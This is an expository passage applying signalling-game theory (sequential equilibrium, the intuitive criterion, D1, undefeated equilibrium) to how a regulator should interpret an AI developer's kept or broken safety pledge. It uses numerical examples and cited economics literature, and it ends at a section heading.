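Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.7 that a developer is careful rather than opportunistic, and has always read its pledge to pause as conditional on what competitors did. The observer thinks a careful developer whose competitors made no similar pledge would revise its own with probability, say, 0.6, and an opportunistic one would do so with probability 0.8. After the revision, the observer's probability that the developer is careful falls to 0.42/(0.42 + 0.24), or about 0.64.

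The second observer read the pledge as unconditional. A careful developer would then almost never drop it, say with probability 0.05, while an opportunist would do so with probability 0.4. The probability that the developer is careful becomes 0.035/(0.035 + 0.12), or about 0.23. If both observers used the regulator's threshold of 0.6, the first would leave the developer alone and the second would restrict it. Both calculated correctly, but they disagree about what the developer promised, and arguing about its character won't help them agree until they settle that.

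An observer who had thought the two readings equally likely would end at about 0.56. The same observer would also raise the probability that the pledge was conditional from 0.5 to 0.81, because a revision has a total probability of 0.66 on the conditional reading and 0.155 on the unconditional one. This inference is legitimate but easy to abuse. Someone who admires the developer can decide after every revision that the promise was never firm, and then no revision will ever count against the developer. Observers can guard against this by writing down how they understand a promise on the day the developer makes it.

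The observers also had different evidence. A regulator with only the text would have found an escape clause and a right to revise the policy. Habryka had the text and, by his account, a dozen private assurances that made the promise sound firmer than the text did. If the employees who gave those assurances were sincere, the assurances are evidence that the company had not settled what its promise meant. If some employees knew that the promise was weaker than they made it sound, their assurances were deceptive, and people who relied on them would have reason to distrust the company's later promises too. The published policies don't show which is true, but internal messages from 2023 and 2024 might.

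## Beliefs after a breach that was supposed never to happen

If the regulator was certain that neither type of developer would break its promise, Bayes' rule can't give the probabilities of the two types after a breach, because it divides zero by zero. The regulator still has to choose between restricting the developer and leaving it alone, and the better choice depends on those probabilities.

### Kreps and Wilson's definition

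Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, dealt with this problem by making beliefs part of the equilibrium. Their solution is a pair (σ, μ), called an assessment. The first part, σ, gives a strategy for every player. The second, μ, is a system of beliefs that gives, at each information set, a probability to each history that could have led there. In the running example, μ includes the regulator's probability of "careful" after a kept promise and after a breach, even if σ gives the breach probability zero.

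An assessment is a sequential equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- Sequential rationality. At every information set, the player who moves there has a strategy that is optimal from that point on, given the player's beliefs and the other players' strategies.
- Consistency. There is a sequence of strategy profiles σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on that approaches σ, and each of them gives every possible action a positive probability. Bayes' rule then produces exactly one system of beliefs for each profile, μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and these approach μ.

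The first condition covers information sets that nobody expects to reach, so the regulator can't deter a breach by threatening a response it wouldn't want to carry out.

The second condition is easier to picture if each type of developer means to keep its promise but has a tiny chance of releasing the model by accident. A breach then has positive probability, so Bayes' rule works, and we can follow the regulator's belief as the chance of an accident shrinks towards zero. As Rasmusen points out, the assessment has to be the limit of some such sequence, though not of every one.

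### The same payoffs support keeping and breaking

Finding the equilibria requires the developer's payoffs. The gain from an early release, which varied from case to case earlier, is now fixed at 1 for a careful developer and 3 for an opportunistic one. Keeping the promise without being restricted is worth 0, and restriction subtracts 4 in every case.

| | Regulator leaves it alone | Regulator restricts it |
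|---|---|---|
| Either type keeps the promise | 0 | −4 |
| Careful developer breaks it | 1 | −3 |
| Opportunistic developer breaks it | 3 | −1 |

The regulator's losses are the same as before, so it restricts a developer when its probability of "careful" is below 0.6.

Suppose both types keep the promise, and the regulator would leave alone a developer that keeps it and restrict one that breaks it. A careful developer that broke the promise would get −3 instead of 0, and an opportunist would get −1 instead of 0, so neither wants to. After a kept promise the regulator's belief is still 0.7, and leaving the developer alone is its best response. After a breach, restriction is its best response for any belief below 0.6. "Both keep" is therefore a sequential equilibrium with a post-breach belief of 0.5, 0.2 or even 0, provided the belief is consistent. (It also survives at exactly 0.6, where the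 regulator is indifferent, if the regulator would restrict at least three-quarters of the developers that break their promises.)

Now suppose both types break the promise. Everyone expects a breach, so Bayes' rule applies and the regulator's belief after one is the prior, 0.7. The regulator leaves the developer alone, so the careful developer gets 1 and the opportunist gets 3. Either type would get 0 by keeping the promise if the regulator then left it alone, and −4 if the regulator restricted it, so neither wants to keep it. "Both break" is therefore also a sequential equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the regulator's belief after a kept promise, which nobody expects, doesn't affect what the developer does.

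There is also a mixed equilibrium in which the opportunist always breaks the promise, the careful developer breaks it about 64% of the time, and the regulator restricts a quarter of the developers that break it. A breach is then on the equilibrium path, and it puts the regulator's belief at exactly 0.6.

The regulator never restricts anyone in either of the two unmixed equilibria, but the public gets the safeguard before the model in only one of them. The prior, the payoffs and the regulator's losses are the same in both, so an analyst who knows all of them still can't tell whether the developer will keep its word.

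### Why consistency allows any belief here

Sobel's point that sequential equilibrium permits any belief after an unexpected move is easy to prove for the running example. Let a careful developer slip with probability ε*a* and an opportunist with probability ε*b*, where *a* and *b* are fixed positive numbers and ε shrinks towards zero. For any small positive ε, the regulator's belief after a breach is

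0.7ε*a* / (0.7ε*a* + 0.3ε*b*) = 0.7*a* / (0.7*a* + 0.3*b*).

The ε cancels, so the belief stays the same however rare the slips become. It depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, and the definition puts no limits on that ratio. To reach a chosen belief *q* between 0 and 1, set

*a*/*b* = 3*q* / (7 × (1 − *q*)).

The regulator's strategy must also be fully mixed along the way, but the regulator's slips come after the breach, so they don't affect its beliefs about the developer.

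That leaves the endpoints, 0 and 1, which no fixed ratio can produce. To get 0, let the careful developer slip with probability ε² and the opportunist with probability ε. The belief is then

0.7ε² / (0.7ε² + 0.3ε) = 0.7ε / (0.7ε + 0.3).

This is about 0.02 when ε is 0.01 and about 0.002 when ε is 0.001, and it approaches 0 as ε approaches 0. If the two rates are swapped, it approaches 1 instead. Every belief from 0 to 1 inclusive is therefore consistent with "both keep", whereas the belief after a kept promise can only approach 0.7.

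| Careful slips to opportunist slips | Belief after a breach | Best response | Does "both keep" hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.21 | Restrict | Yes |
| 1 to 2 | 0.54 | Restrict | Yes |
| 1 to 1 | 0.70 | Leave alone | No |
| 9 to 1 | 0.95 | Leave alone | No |

If careful developers and opportunists slip equally often, a breach leaves the regulator's belief unchanged. Economists call this way of forming beliefs passive conjectures, and it seems a natural default for a pure accident. But "both keep" fails at that belief. It holds only if opportunists slip at least 14/9 (about 1.56) times as often as careful developers, the same break-even ratio that applies to any evidence.

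The ratio of 1 to 9 comes from one of Rasmusen's examples. A firm threatens to fight any rival that enters its market, though fighting is profitable only if the rival is weak. The threat keeps both strong and weak rivals out, but it depends on the firm believing that weak rivals would enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones. Rasmusen says this belief doesn't violate Bayes' rule but has no justification.

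The formula for the regulator's belief does not include payoffs. An opportunist gains three times as much from an early release as a careful developer does, but this difference does not affect which beliefs are consistent. Consistency can even permit the belief that a player has made an obvious mistake. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) describes a sequential equilibrium in which a player who tries a risky option and then returns to the safe one convinces the other player that the risky option succeeded. A player who had succeeded would always do better to stay with the risky option, so the other player is certain that the first has made a mistake. Economists have proposed refinements that restrict such beliefs based on who would gain from the unexpected move.

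### What consistency rules out in larger games

The running example has one developer, one regulator and one surprising move, and consistency restricts beliefs least in this setting. It imposes real restrictions when there are more observers or more moves.

Consistency requires observers with the same information to have the same belief. A rival developer that watches the breach alongside the regulator can't put the probability of "careful" at 0.65 while the regulator puts it at 0.21, because the same sequence of slips has to generate both beliefs. Bonanno's *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision* shows that in games without chance moves, consistency implies that all players rank possible histories by plausibility in the same way and would revise their beliefs identically on the same news. They can still disagree during the game if they have seen different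 things.

Even then, their beliefs have to be related. Suppose the regulator has a confidential audit result that the developer hasn't seen. Careful developers pass the audit 80% of the time and opportunists 40%. If careful developers and opportunists slip in the ratio 1 to 9, the regulator's probability that the developer is careful after a breach is 0.34 if it passed and 0.08 if it failed. Another ratio would change both figures, but the odds after a pass would still be six times the odds after a fail, except at the endpoints. Without this requirement, the regulator could respond to a breach by trusting developers that failed the audit and distrusting those that passed. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) uses the requirement in a model of trade, where the party who receives an unexpected price offer has private information about what the goods are worth. The beliefs for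 every possible piece of private information must come from the same sequence of slips.

Consistency also prevents a player from signalling something it doesn't know. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025) gives an example that translates easily to AI. A developer doesn't know whether its safeguard works, and the probability that it does is one half. The developer chooses a test, and the regulator sees the test and the result. The regulator gains 1 from approving a safeguard that works and loses 2 from approving one that doesn't, while the developer wants approval either way. A lenient test passes every working safeguard and half of the others, so after a pass the probability that the safeguard works is 2/3, and the regulator just breaks even by approving it. The developer would like to use this test.

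Under a weaker definition of equilibrium, the regulator could treat the choice of the lenient test as proof that the safeguard doesn't work, even after a pass. The developer would then choose a perfectly accurate test to avoid that reaction. But a developer that doesn't know whether its safeguard works is equally likely to pick the lenient test by accident whether or not it does. Consistency therefore requires the regulator to assign a probability of 2/3 to the safeguard working after a pass, and Watson finds that in a version with finitely many tests, the developer picks one close to the lenient test. The consistency requirement makes the regulator worse off here, because it rules out the unfounded suspicion that would have led the developer to choose the perfect test. That test is worth 0.5 to the regulator on average, while the lenient one is worth nothing.

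For the same reason, one developer's breach can't change the regulator's opinion of another developer if their types are independent and neither knows the other's type. If the regulator thinks developers share investors or engineers, it has to build that connection into its prior.

Finally, the regulator's beliefs at successive points have to fit together. Suppose it put the probability of "careful" at 0.21 after the breach, and the developer then withdrew the model. If careful developers would do this half the time and opportunists one time in ten, the regulator's belief must rise to 0.56. It can't return to 0.7 on the grounds that the episode was unexpected. If the regulator had instead decided that only an opportunist could have broken the promise, which consistency permits, its belief would be 0 and would have to stay there, because opportunists sometimes withdraw models too. A careful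 developer could then never regain the regulator's trust.

### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and plain consistency

Applied economists more often use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which doesn't involve slips. In Rasmusen's version, strategies must be optimal at every point given the players' beliefs, and beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever possible. Rasmusen finds sequential equilibrium's further condition about limits reasonable but thinks it adds more difficulty than usefulness. Every sequential equilibrium is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but the reverse doesn't hold. In the running example, both concepts allow any belief after a breach.

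They differ in larger games, though how much depends on what "wherever possible" means. Watson complains that some papers use perfect Bayesian equilibrium without defining it, so readers have to guess what it assumes about beliefs. Even the weakest version has more than one definition. Watson describes it as optimal play everywhere plus Bayes' rule on the equilibrium path. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) attributes to the economist Roger Myerson a version that requires optimal play only at information sets that players reach with positive probability. Under that definition, "both keep" would hold even if the regulator believed after a breach that the developer was careful with probability 0.9. The regulator would then have no reason to carry out its threat to restrict the developer, but the threat would never be tested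 because no breach would occur.

Kreps and Wilson define sequential equilibrium only for finite games, but a developer can choose a release date or a safety budget from a continuous range. This limitation is part of why the alternatives are popular. Myerson and Reny (2015), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Types and Actions*, explain why replacing the range with a fine grid isn't enough. Restricting players to a finite list of actions can create opportunities for signalling that the original game didn't have, and the resulting equilibria can look wrong even as the grid gets finer.

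Watson proposes a condition called plain consistency that also works for infinite games. If news has two parts that a player had considered independent, and Bayes' rule applies to one of them, the player must use it there, even if the other part had zero probability.

Suppose the regulator is watching two developers whose types are independent. It was certain that the first would keep its promise. It gave the second a 0.7 probability of being careful, and thought it would break its promise with probability 0.1 if careful and 0.5 if opportunistic. The first developer then breaks its promise and the second keeps its own. The regulator had given this combination zero probability, so under the weakest definitions it may believe anything about either developer. Under plain consistency, it must raise its probability that the second developer is careful to 0.81, just as it would have if the first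 had kept its promise. It may still believe anything about the first developer, because that developer knew its own type and could have acted on it.

Unlike sequential equilibrium, plain consistency lets two players who receive the same information update differently if what they learn had zero probability beforehand. This suits broken safety commitments better, because companies and governments that never expected a breach haven't agreed in advance how to interpret one. Informed observers disagreed sharply even over Anthropic's announced revision. The "both keep" equilibrium doesn't require agreement either. The developer must foresee that the regulator would restrict it after a breach, but a rival can interpret the breach differently.

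### Beliefs that no single conjecture produces

A regulator surprised by a breach might conclude that it had misjudged the developers' strategies, form a new theory of them, and use Bayes' rule to derive its beliefs from that theory. Kreps and Wilson claimed that every consistent belief can arise in this way from a single alternative conjecture about strategies, a property called structural consistency. Kreps and Ramey (1987) gave a counterexample in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*.

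Suppose a regulator expects two developers, A and B, to keep their promises, then learns that at least one of them didn't, but not which. Each developer breaks its promise independently with probability ε. When ε is 0.01, the probability that both broke their promises, given the news, is about 0.005. In the limit as ε approaches zero, the regulator believes with probability one half that only A broke its promise, with probability one half that only B did, and with probability zero that both did.

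No single conjecture produces the belief that either A or B broke its promise, but not both. If the regulator thinks that either could be the only culprit, its conjecture must give each a positive probability of breaking its promise. If the two act independently, the probability that both did so is then positive as well. The belief can therefore arise only as a limit of the beliefs that such conjectures produce.

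Kreps and Ramey found a second problem even when a single conjecture does work. Suppose the two promises come due one after the other, in random order. The regulator learns that the first promise to come due was broken, but not whether it was A's or B's. It can reasonably suspect A and B equally if it conjectures that each breaks its promise with the same positive probability. Under that conjecture, the other developer might break its promise too. But sequential rationality requires the regulator to choose its response assuming that everyone returns to the equilibrium strategies, so the other developer will certainly keep its promise.

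The conflict hardly matters if breaches are accidents, because the conjectured probability can be tiny. It matters a lot if the first breach suggests that developers in general have stopped keeping their promises. A regulator should then be checking on the second developer, but the theory implies that there is no need to worry.

Kreps and Ramey show that both difficulties disappear if the regulator may combine several conjectures. It could give probability one half to "A breaks its promise and B keeps it" and one half to the reverse. But the two developers' conduct is then correlated, because a regulator who learned that A broke its promise would conclude that B kept its own. Kreps and Ramey remark that once an analyst allows this kind of correlation, other kinds may seem just as reasonable, including some that sequential equilibrium forbids. For AI developers, an obvious alternative is a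 positive correlation between breaches. If A broke its promise because competition had become fierce, B is more likely to have broken its promise too.

### A test of coherence that leaves the belief open

Economists have long been uneasy about consistency. Bonanno calls it "purely technical", in contrast to sequential rationality, which has a clear meaning. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, report that Kreps and Wilson said they were dissatisfied with the definition, and that Kreps later thought "a lot of bodies are buried" in it. Checking whether an assessment is consistent is also hard in large games. The definition requires certain sequences but doesn't explain how to find them, and most of Cao and Dang's paper is a method for constructing them.

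Defenders can reply that sequential equilibrium tests coherence and was never meant to predict what anyone will believe. Kreps and Wilson did present it as a criterion that an equilibrium should satisfy. The test rejects a theorist's proposed strategies if no coherent belief would make the players follow through. It would reject "both keep" if restriction did more harm than good even against an opportunist, because the regulator would then not want to impose it, whatever it believed. It would also reject a proposal in which the regulator says its belief stays at 0.7 after a breach but threatens restriction anyway.

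This defence describes the definition correctly, but economists also use the concept to make predictions. Cao and Dang list applications to antitrust enforcement, banking and asset bubbles, and cite experiments by Camerer and Weigelt in which the concept predicted how people behaved in a lending game. A successful prediction in one game doesn't show that the concept can guide beliefs after an event the model had ruled out, because so many beliefs would have passed the test.

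In *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, Milchtaich (2023) makes the main objection to this freedom. Analysts choose off-path beliefs much as they choose strategies, but strategies have to be optimal, while the beliefs can be largely arbitrary. Analysts often think of an equilibrium as a convention that lasts because nobody gains by departing from it. A belief about an event that never happens can't last for that reason, since nothing in the players' experience would confirm or correct it. Milchtaich concludes that an action shouldn't count as justified when an equally reasonable belief would make a different action better.

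The objection describes "both keep" well. An analyst can set the post-breach belief at 0.21 to show that fear of the regulator keeps developers honest, or at 0.7 to make the equilibrium disappear and show that voluntary promises are worthless. Either choice uses the concept correctly. This happens in published work too. Watson notes that a main result in a 2021 paper by Krähmer depends on a construction like the one in which a regulator treats a passed test as proof of failure.

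An analyst also can't easily discover the regulator's real belief by asking it to bet in advance. Siniscalchi (2020) considers a player, Bob, who is certain that another player, Ann, will stay out of a game. If Bob is offered a bet on what Ann will do if she enters, sequential rationality doesn't restrict which side he takes, because he is certain she won't enter. A regulator that is certain there will be no breach would likewise have no reason to prefer either side of a bet on who would commit one. Real regulators are seldom that certain. If a regulator gives a breach even a 1% probability, the bet has some value to it, and its choice reveals something about its belief.

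Milchtaich's remedy is to accept a set of strategies only if it is a sequential equilibrium under every consistent belief. "Both keep" fails this test because restriction stops being the regulator's best response once the belief rises above 0.6. An extended version of the test lets the analyst leave the regulator's response to a kept promise unspecified. "Both break" passes this version because the developer prefers to break the promise whatever the regulator's response.

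The test is useful for finding out which results depend on a chosen belief, but it doesn't show that developers will break their promises. It rejects "both keep" because some consistent beliefs undermine it, however implausible those beliefs are. Milchtaich accepts that beliefs should also reflect the interests of the player who made the unexpected move, and that doing so can let more equilibria pass. For example, a regulator might have good reason to think that opportunists are much more likely to release a model early.

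Analysts can avoid the worst of the problem by reporting the whole range of beliefs that supports their result. For "both keep" the range is 0 to 0.6, and people who know how AI companies control their releases can argue about whether opportunists would slip often enough to put the belief in that range. If a paper reports only that the regulator believes 0.21 after a breach, readers can't tell that the conclusion would still hold at 0.5 but fail at 0.7.

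## Narrowing the belief by asking who would gain from the breach

Consistency treats a breach as a slip, so it permits any belief about which type of developer committed it. A company rarely releases a model by accident, and whoever approves the launch presumably expects the company to gain from it. An observer can therefore narrow the belief by asking which type of developer could have hoped to gain. Economists call this forward induction. The observer assumes that an unexpected move was deliberate and infers from it what the player knows or intends.

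In the "both keep" equilibrium, either type of developer gets 0 by keeping its promise, so a developer that deliberately breaks it must have hoped for more than 0. Let *q* now stand for the chance that the regulator restricts a developer after a breach. Restriction still lowers the payoff of either type by 4, so the expected payoff from breaking the promise is the gain from an early release minus 4*q*. The table gives three versions of the example, which differ only in those gains.

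| Version | Careful developer's gain | Opportunist's gain | Careful developer profits if | Opportunist profits if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 | Never | *q* is below 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | *q* is below 0.25 | *q* is below 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | *q* is below 0.5 | *q* is below 0.25 |

The second version has the payoffs used so far. The prior is still 0.7 and the regulator's threshold is still 0.6.

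### The intuitive criterion

In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test of equilibria that they called the intuitive criterion. An analyst applies it to an unexpected move in four steps:

1. Work out what each type gets in the proposed equilibrium.
2. Find the most that each type could get from the unexpected move, if the receiver's response is optimal for at least one belief.
3. Give probability zero to any type that would do worse than in equilibrium even then, provided that at least one type remains.
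4. Reject the equilibrium if some type would be sure to gain from the move, given that the receiver responds optimally to a belief about the remaining types only.

Let *u*\*(*t*) be the equilibrium payoff of type *t*, and *u*(*t*, *a*) its payoff from the unexpected move when the receiver responds with *a*. The types that remain after the third step are those whose maximum *u*(*t*, *a*) is at least *u*\*(*t*). The equilibrium fails if, for some type, the minimum of *u*(*t*, *a*) over the responses still possible is greater than *u*\*(*t*).

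In version 1, the careful developer values the safeguard so much that an early release leaves it worse off even without restriction. It would get at most −1 from a breach, compared with 0 from keeping the promise. An opportunist could get 3, so the regulator concludes that an opportunist broke the promise and restricts it. The opportunist then gets −1, and "both keep" passes the test. Unlike the 1 to 9 ratio of slips in Rasmusen's example, this suspicion is justified, because only an opportunist could have gained from the early release.

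Version 1 also has a strange equilibrium in which both types break the promise. The regulator leaves them alone but would restrict a developer that kept its promise, believing it to be an opportunist. Consistency permits this belief. An opportunist gets 3 in this equilibrium and could get at most 0 by keeping the promise, while a careful developer could improve from −1 to 0. Under the intuitive criterion, the regulator must therefore believe that a developer that keeps its promise is careful, and leave it alone. Careful developers then prefer to keep their promises, so the equilibrium fails. "Both keep" is the only equilibrium of version 1 that satisfies the criterion.

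In the lecture *Signaling Games*, Wolitzky (2024) describes this reasoning as an implicit speech by the player who makes the unexpected move. A developer that kept its promise while everyone else broke theirs could tell the regulator, "You should believe I am careful, because an opportunist would have had no reason to do this."

### D1 and divinity

In version 2, both types would gain from an early release if the regulator left them alone. The intuitive criterion therefore rules out neither type, so the regulator may still hold any belief after a breach. *The Intuitive and Divinity Criterion* (Munoz-Garcia and Espinola-Arredondo, 2011) presents other economic settings in which the intuitive criterion doesn't reduce the number of equilibria but a stricter test does.

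The stricter tests come from Banks and Sobel (1987), in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*. They compare how favourable the receiver's response has to be before each type would want to make the move. The version that economists call D1 works as follows:

1. For each type, list every response that would make the move at least as good for it as the equilibrium.
2. If some other type would strictly gain under every response on that list, give the first type probability zero.
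3. Accept the equilibrium only if there is a single response that is optimal for some remaining belief and that deters all the types.

Let *D*(*t*) be the set of responses under which type *t* strictly gains, and *D*⁰(*t*) the set under which it is indifferent. The second step eliminates *t* when *D*(*t*) ∪ *D*⁰(*t*) ⊆ *D*(*t*′) for some other type *t*′.

In version 2, the regulator's possible responses are all values of *q* from 0 to 1, because a regulator whose belief is exactly 0.6 is indifferent and could restrict with any probability. A careful developer is willing to break the promise if *q* is at most 0.25, and an opportunist would strictly gain at all of those values. If *q* is 0.5, only the opportunist gains. Under D1, the regulator therefore assigns the careful developer probability zero after a breach and restricts, so "both keep" passes the test.

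Banks and Sobel's own concept, divinity, is milder. The type with less to gain need not be ruled out, but its probability can't rise above the prior. In version 2, the regulator's belief after a breach can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.7. Most of that range leads to restriction, so divinity allows "both keep", but it also allows the regulator to stay at 0.7 and do nothing. Banks and Sobel proved that every signalling game has at least one equilibrium that passes this test.

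In version 2, D1 narrows the regulator's belief but doesn't predict what developers will do. "Both break" also passes, because neither type could gain by keeping the promise, so D1 has nothing to compare. In the mixed equilibrium, some developers keep their promises and others break theirs, so neither action is a surprise and this equilibrium passes too. An analyst who accepts D1 knows how a regulator should interpret a breach if everyone expected developers to keep their promises, but not whether that expectation is justified.

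With three types, D1 may not narrow the belief at all. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a firm of high, medium or low quality can hire a worker, who wants to match her effort to the firm's quality. In one equilibrium, no firm hires, because the worker would assume that any firm that hired her was low-quality, so she would make little effort. D1 accepts this equilibrium because neither of the better types gains from hiring in every case in which the low-quality firm does, although in each of those cases at least one of them gains. A still stricter test, "never a weak best response" (NWBR), rejects the equilibrium because it compares each type with all the others together.

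### When the careful developer has more to gain

In version 3, the careful developer wants the early release more than the opportunist does. Its greatest fear is that a reckless rival will overtake it, and it thinks staying ahead would do more for safety than waiting. Its gain from the release is 2, and the opportunist's is 1 because the opportunist expects only a modest commercial advantage.

Both could still profit from a breach, so the intuitive criterion again rules out neither. But D1 now eliminates the opportunist, because an opportunist is willing to break the promise only if *q* is at most 0.25, while a careful developer gains whenever *q* is below 0.5. The regulator concludes that a developer that broke its promise must be careful, and leaves it alone. Once developers expect this, the careful one gets 2 by breaking its promise and the opportunist gets 1, so "both keep" is no longer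 an equilibrium and only "both break" remains. Divinity is enough to produce this result, because it requires a belief of at least 0.7, which is above the regulator's threshold.

Versions 2 and 3 have the same prior, the same cost of restriction and the same losses for the regulator, but they lead to opposite beliefs because the developers' gains differ. Observers of AI companies disagree about those gains. Anthropic's central argument for dropping its general promise to pause was that pausing alone would make the world less safe, which amounts to claiming that the payoffs are like those in version 3. A critic who thinks the company mainly wanted to protect its revenue believes the payoffs are closer to those in version 2. Forward induction can't settle that dispute, because it takes the payoffs as given.

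Asking who would gain from the breach can even make the regulator's belief less accurate if the regulator gets the payoffs from the developer. If an opportunistic developer claims that it feared a reckless rival, a regulator that accepts this and then applies D1 will become certain that the developer is careful. Internal sales forecasts from before the breach are better evidence of the gains, as are earlier decisions in which safety and revenue conflicted.

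D1 is also sensitive to small errors in those estimates. Suppose the opportunist gains 3 from a breach. The regulator must then attribute the breach to an opportunist if the careful developer would gain 2.9, but to a careful developer if it would gain 3.1. Nobody can estimate a company's motives that accurately. The loss from restriction matters too, because D1 compares each type's gain with its loss. In version 2, if the opportunist would lose more than 12 from restriction instead of 4, perhaps because it depends on a single product, D1 would attribute the breach to the careful developer.

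Ordinary updating is less fragile. If the regulator allows for gains that vary from case to case, as in the model that produced breach rates of 0.1 and 0.5, a slightly higher estimate of the careful developer's gain raises the regulator's belief only slightly. A regulator unsure of the payoffs would do better to use such a model than to pick one set of payoffs and apply D1.

### If nobody chose the breach

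Forward induction assumes that the developer meant to do what it did. Rasmusen shows how much depends on this assumption with an example about PhD admissions. Ten per cent of potential applicants love economics and would do well, and the rest would be miserable. When the university admits a student, both gain 20 if the student loves economics and lose 10 if the student hates it. A rejected applicant loses 1 for the trouble of applying. In one equilibrium nobody applies, because the university would reject anyone who did.

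If an application arrives anyway and the university treats it as a mistake that everyone is equally likely to make, it should believe the applicant hates economics with probability 0.9 and reject them. Under the intuitive criterion the probability is 0, because someone who hates economics would lose by applying whether or not the university admitted them. The university should therefore admit the applicant, and the equilibrium fails. Rasmusen also suggests, partly as a joke, that the probability is 1, because anyone foolish enough to apply despite certain rejection could not have the good taste to love economics.

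A regulator can combine the first two kinds of reasoning. Suppose accidents are equally common among careful and opportunistic developers, so an accidental breach would leave the regulator's belief at 0.7. In version 2, a deliberate breach would lower it to 0. If the breach was an accident with probability *s*, the belief is 0.7*s*, and the regulator should restrict the developer unless *s* is above about 0.86. In version 3, the possibility of an accident doesn't change the decision, because the belief would be 0.7 after an accident and 1 after a deliberate breach, both above the threshold.

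It is hard to believe a breach was accidental when the developer announced a product launch, but easier when an employee switched on access for the wrong customers. Release approvals and access logs would often show which happened, and they are easier to check than the developer's aims.

### What keeping the promise would then reveal

A more fundamental objection is the Stiglitz critique, named after the economist Joseph Stiglitz. As Wolitzky summarizes it, if players can make speeches about their unexpected moves, the game should include those speeches and the conclusions people draw from them. In particular, once an observer attributes the unexpected move to one type of player, the expected move also becomes evidence about the player's type.

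Spence's model of schooling shows the problem. As before, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive ones 2, and a level *y* of schooling costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive one *y*/2. Suppose that 70% are more productive, nobody goes to school, and employers pay everyone the average of 1.7. One worker then unexpectedly gets schooling of 0.4. A less productive worker could get at most 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 by doing this, which is less than 1.7, while a more productive one could get 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. By the intuitive criterion, employers must conclude that the worker is more productive and pay 2, so the equilibrium without schooling fails.

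But if this reasoning is right, every more productive worker should go to school. Employers would then realise that workers without schooling are less productive, and pay them 1. The less productive workers would now prefer schooling, which gives them 1.6. Once everyone goes to school, employers learn nothing from schooling, and the wage returns to 1.7. The more productive workers end up with 1.7 − 0.2 = 1.5, less than they had at the start. If workers and employers had foreseen this, the workers would not have gone to school and the employers would not have taken schooling as proof of ability.

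The critique is less damaging in the promise example. In version 3, under D1, the regulator attributes a breach to the careful developer. If every careful developer broke its promise, a kept promise would reveal an opportunist and lead to restriction, so opportunists would break theirs too. A breach would then be uninformative, and the belief would return to 0.7. The regulator still leaves developers alone at 0.7, so this reasoning leads to "both break", the same result as D1. The reasoning doesn't get started in version 2, because the regulator attributes a breach to the opportunist and restricts it, so the opportunist keeps its promise and a kept promise remains uninformative.

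Other approaches are meant to avoid the critique. *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test* (Cai, Riley and Ye, 2006) proposes a test that lets a group of similar types make the unexpected move together, partly to avoid selecting separating equilibria where they make no sense. Wolitzky also describes a 2021 model by Denti in which the observer must spend resources to see the move. Applied to version 1, the model implies that "both keep" can't hold exactly, because if every developer kept its promise, the regulator would stop checking and opportunists would start breaking theirs.

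If the cost of checking is low enough, careful developers in this model always keep their promises, and opportunists occasionally break theirs, just often enough to make checking worthwhile. The opportunists' breach rate falls towards zero as the cost of checking does. Every breach comes from an opportunist, as the intuitive criterion concludes for version 1. But because breaches do happen in this model, the regulator doesn't need a belief about an impossible event. The two methods disagree in some other games.

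### Comparing whole equilibria

In 1993 the economists George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite proposed an alternative called undefeated equilibrium, in which the receiver takes an unexpected move as a sign that the player has a different equilibrium in mind. Suppose some types make that move in a second equilibrium. The second equilibrium defeats the first if all of those types do at least as well in it, at least one does better, and the belief the receiver would hold after the move in the first equilibrium doesn't fit this explanation. If all of those types do strictly better, the belief that fits is the prior restricted to them.

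In the schooling example, the separating equilibrium with the least schooling has *y* = 1, which gives the more productive workers 1.5 and the others 1. In another equilibrium, everyone gets the same tiny amount of schooling and ends up with almost 1.7. Both groups prefer it, so it defeats the separating equilibrium, the one the intuitive criterion selects. This happens whenever more than half the workers are more productive, because the average wage is then above 1.5. *Reconsidering Spence* (Perri, 2014) applies the intuitive criterion, undefeated equilibrium and another solution to a model in which schooling also helps put people in the right jobs. There too, the likely outcome depends on the share of more able people.

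Undefeated equilibrium and D1 give different results for version 2, the base case for broken promises. Both types of developer do better in "both break" than in "both keep". If a breach means that developers have moved to "both break", both types are breaching, so the regulator's belief should stay at 0.7. The regulator would then have no reason to restrict anyone, and "both keep" fails.

| Version | Intuitive criterion | D1 | Undefeated equilibrium |
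|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breach came from an opportunist; "both keep" passes | Breach came from an opportunist; "both keep" passes | "Both keep" passes |
| 2 | Any belief allowed; "both keep" passes | Breach came from an opportunist; "both keep" passes | Belief stays at 0.7; "both keep" fails |
| 3 | Any belief allowed; "both keep" passes | Breach came from a careful developer; "both keep" fails | Belief stays at 0.7; "both keep" fails |

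In version 1, "both keep" passes the undefeated equilibrium test because a careful developer does worse in "both break". But "both break" also passes, because the opportunist does worse in "both keep". The test therefore allows "both break", the strange equilibrium that the intuitive criterion rejects.

The choice between D1 and undefeated equilibrium in version 2 depends partly on the facts. A developer that breaks its promise while the others wait looks like a type with an unusual amount to gain. If several developers break similar promises within a few weeks, it is more plausible that the industry has stopped expecting penalties. The undefeated approach also has a weakness, because it compares only what the developers get. The public loses the safeguard in "both break", and a regulator has no obvious duty to adopt the belief that suits developers best.

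### Laboratory tests

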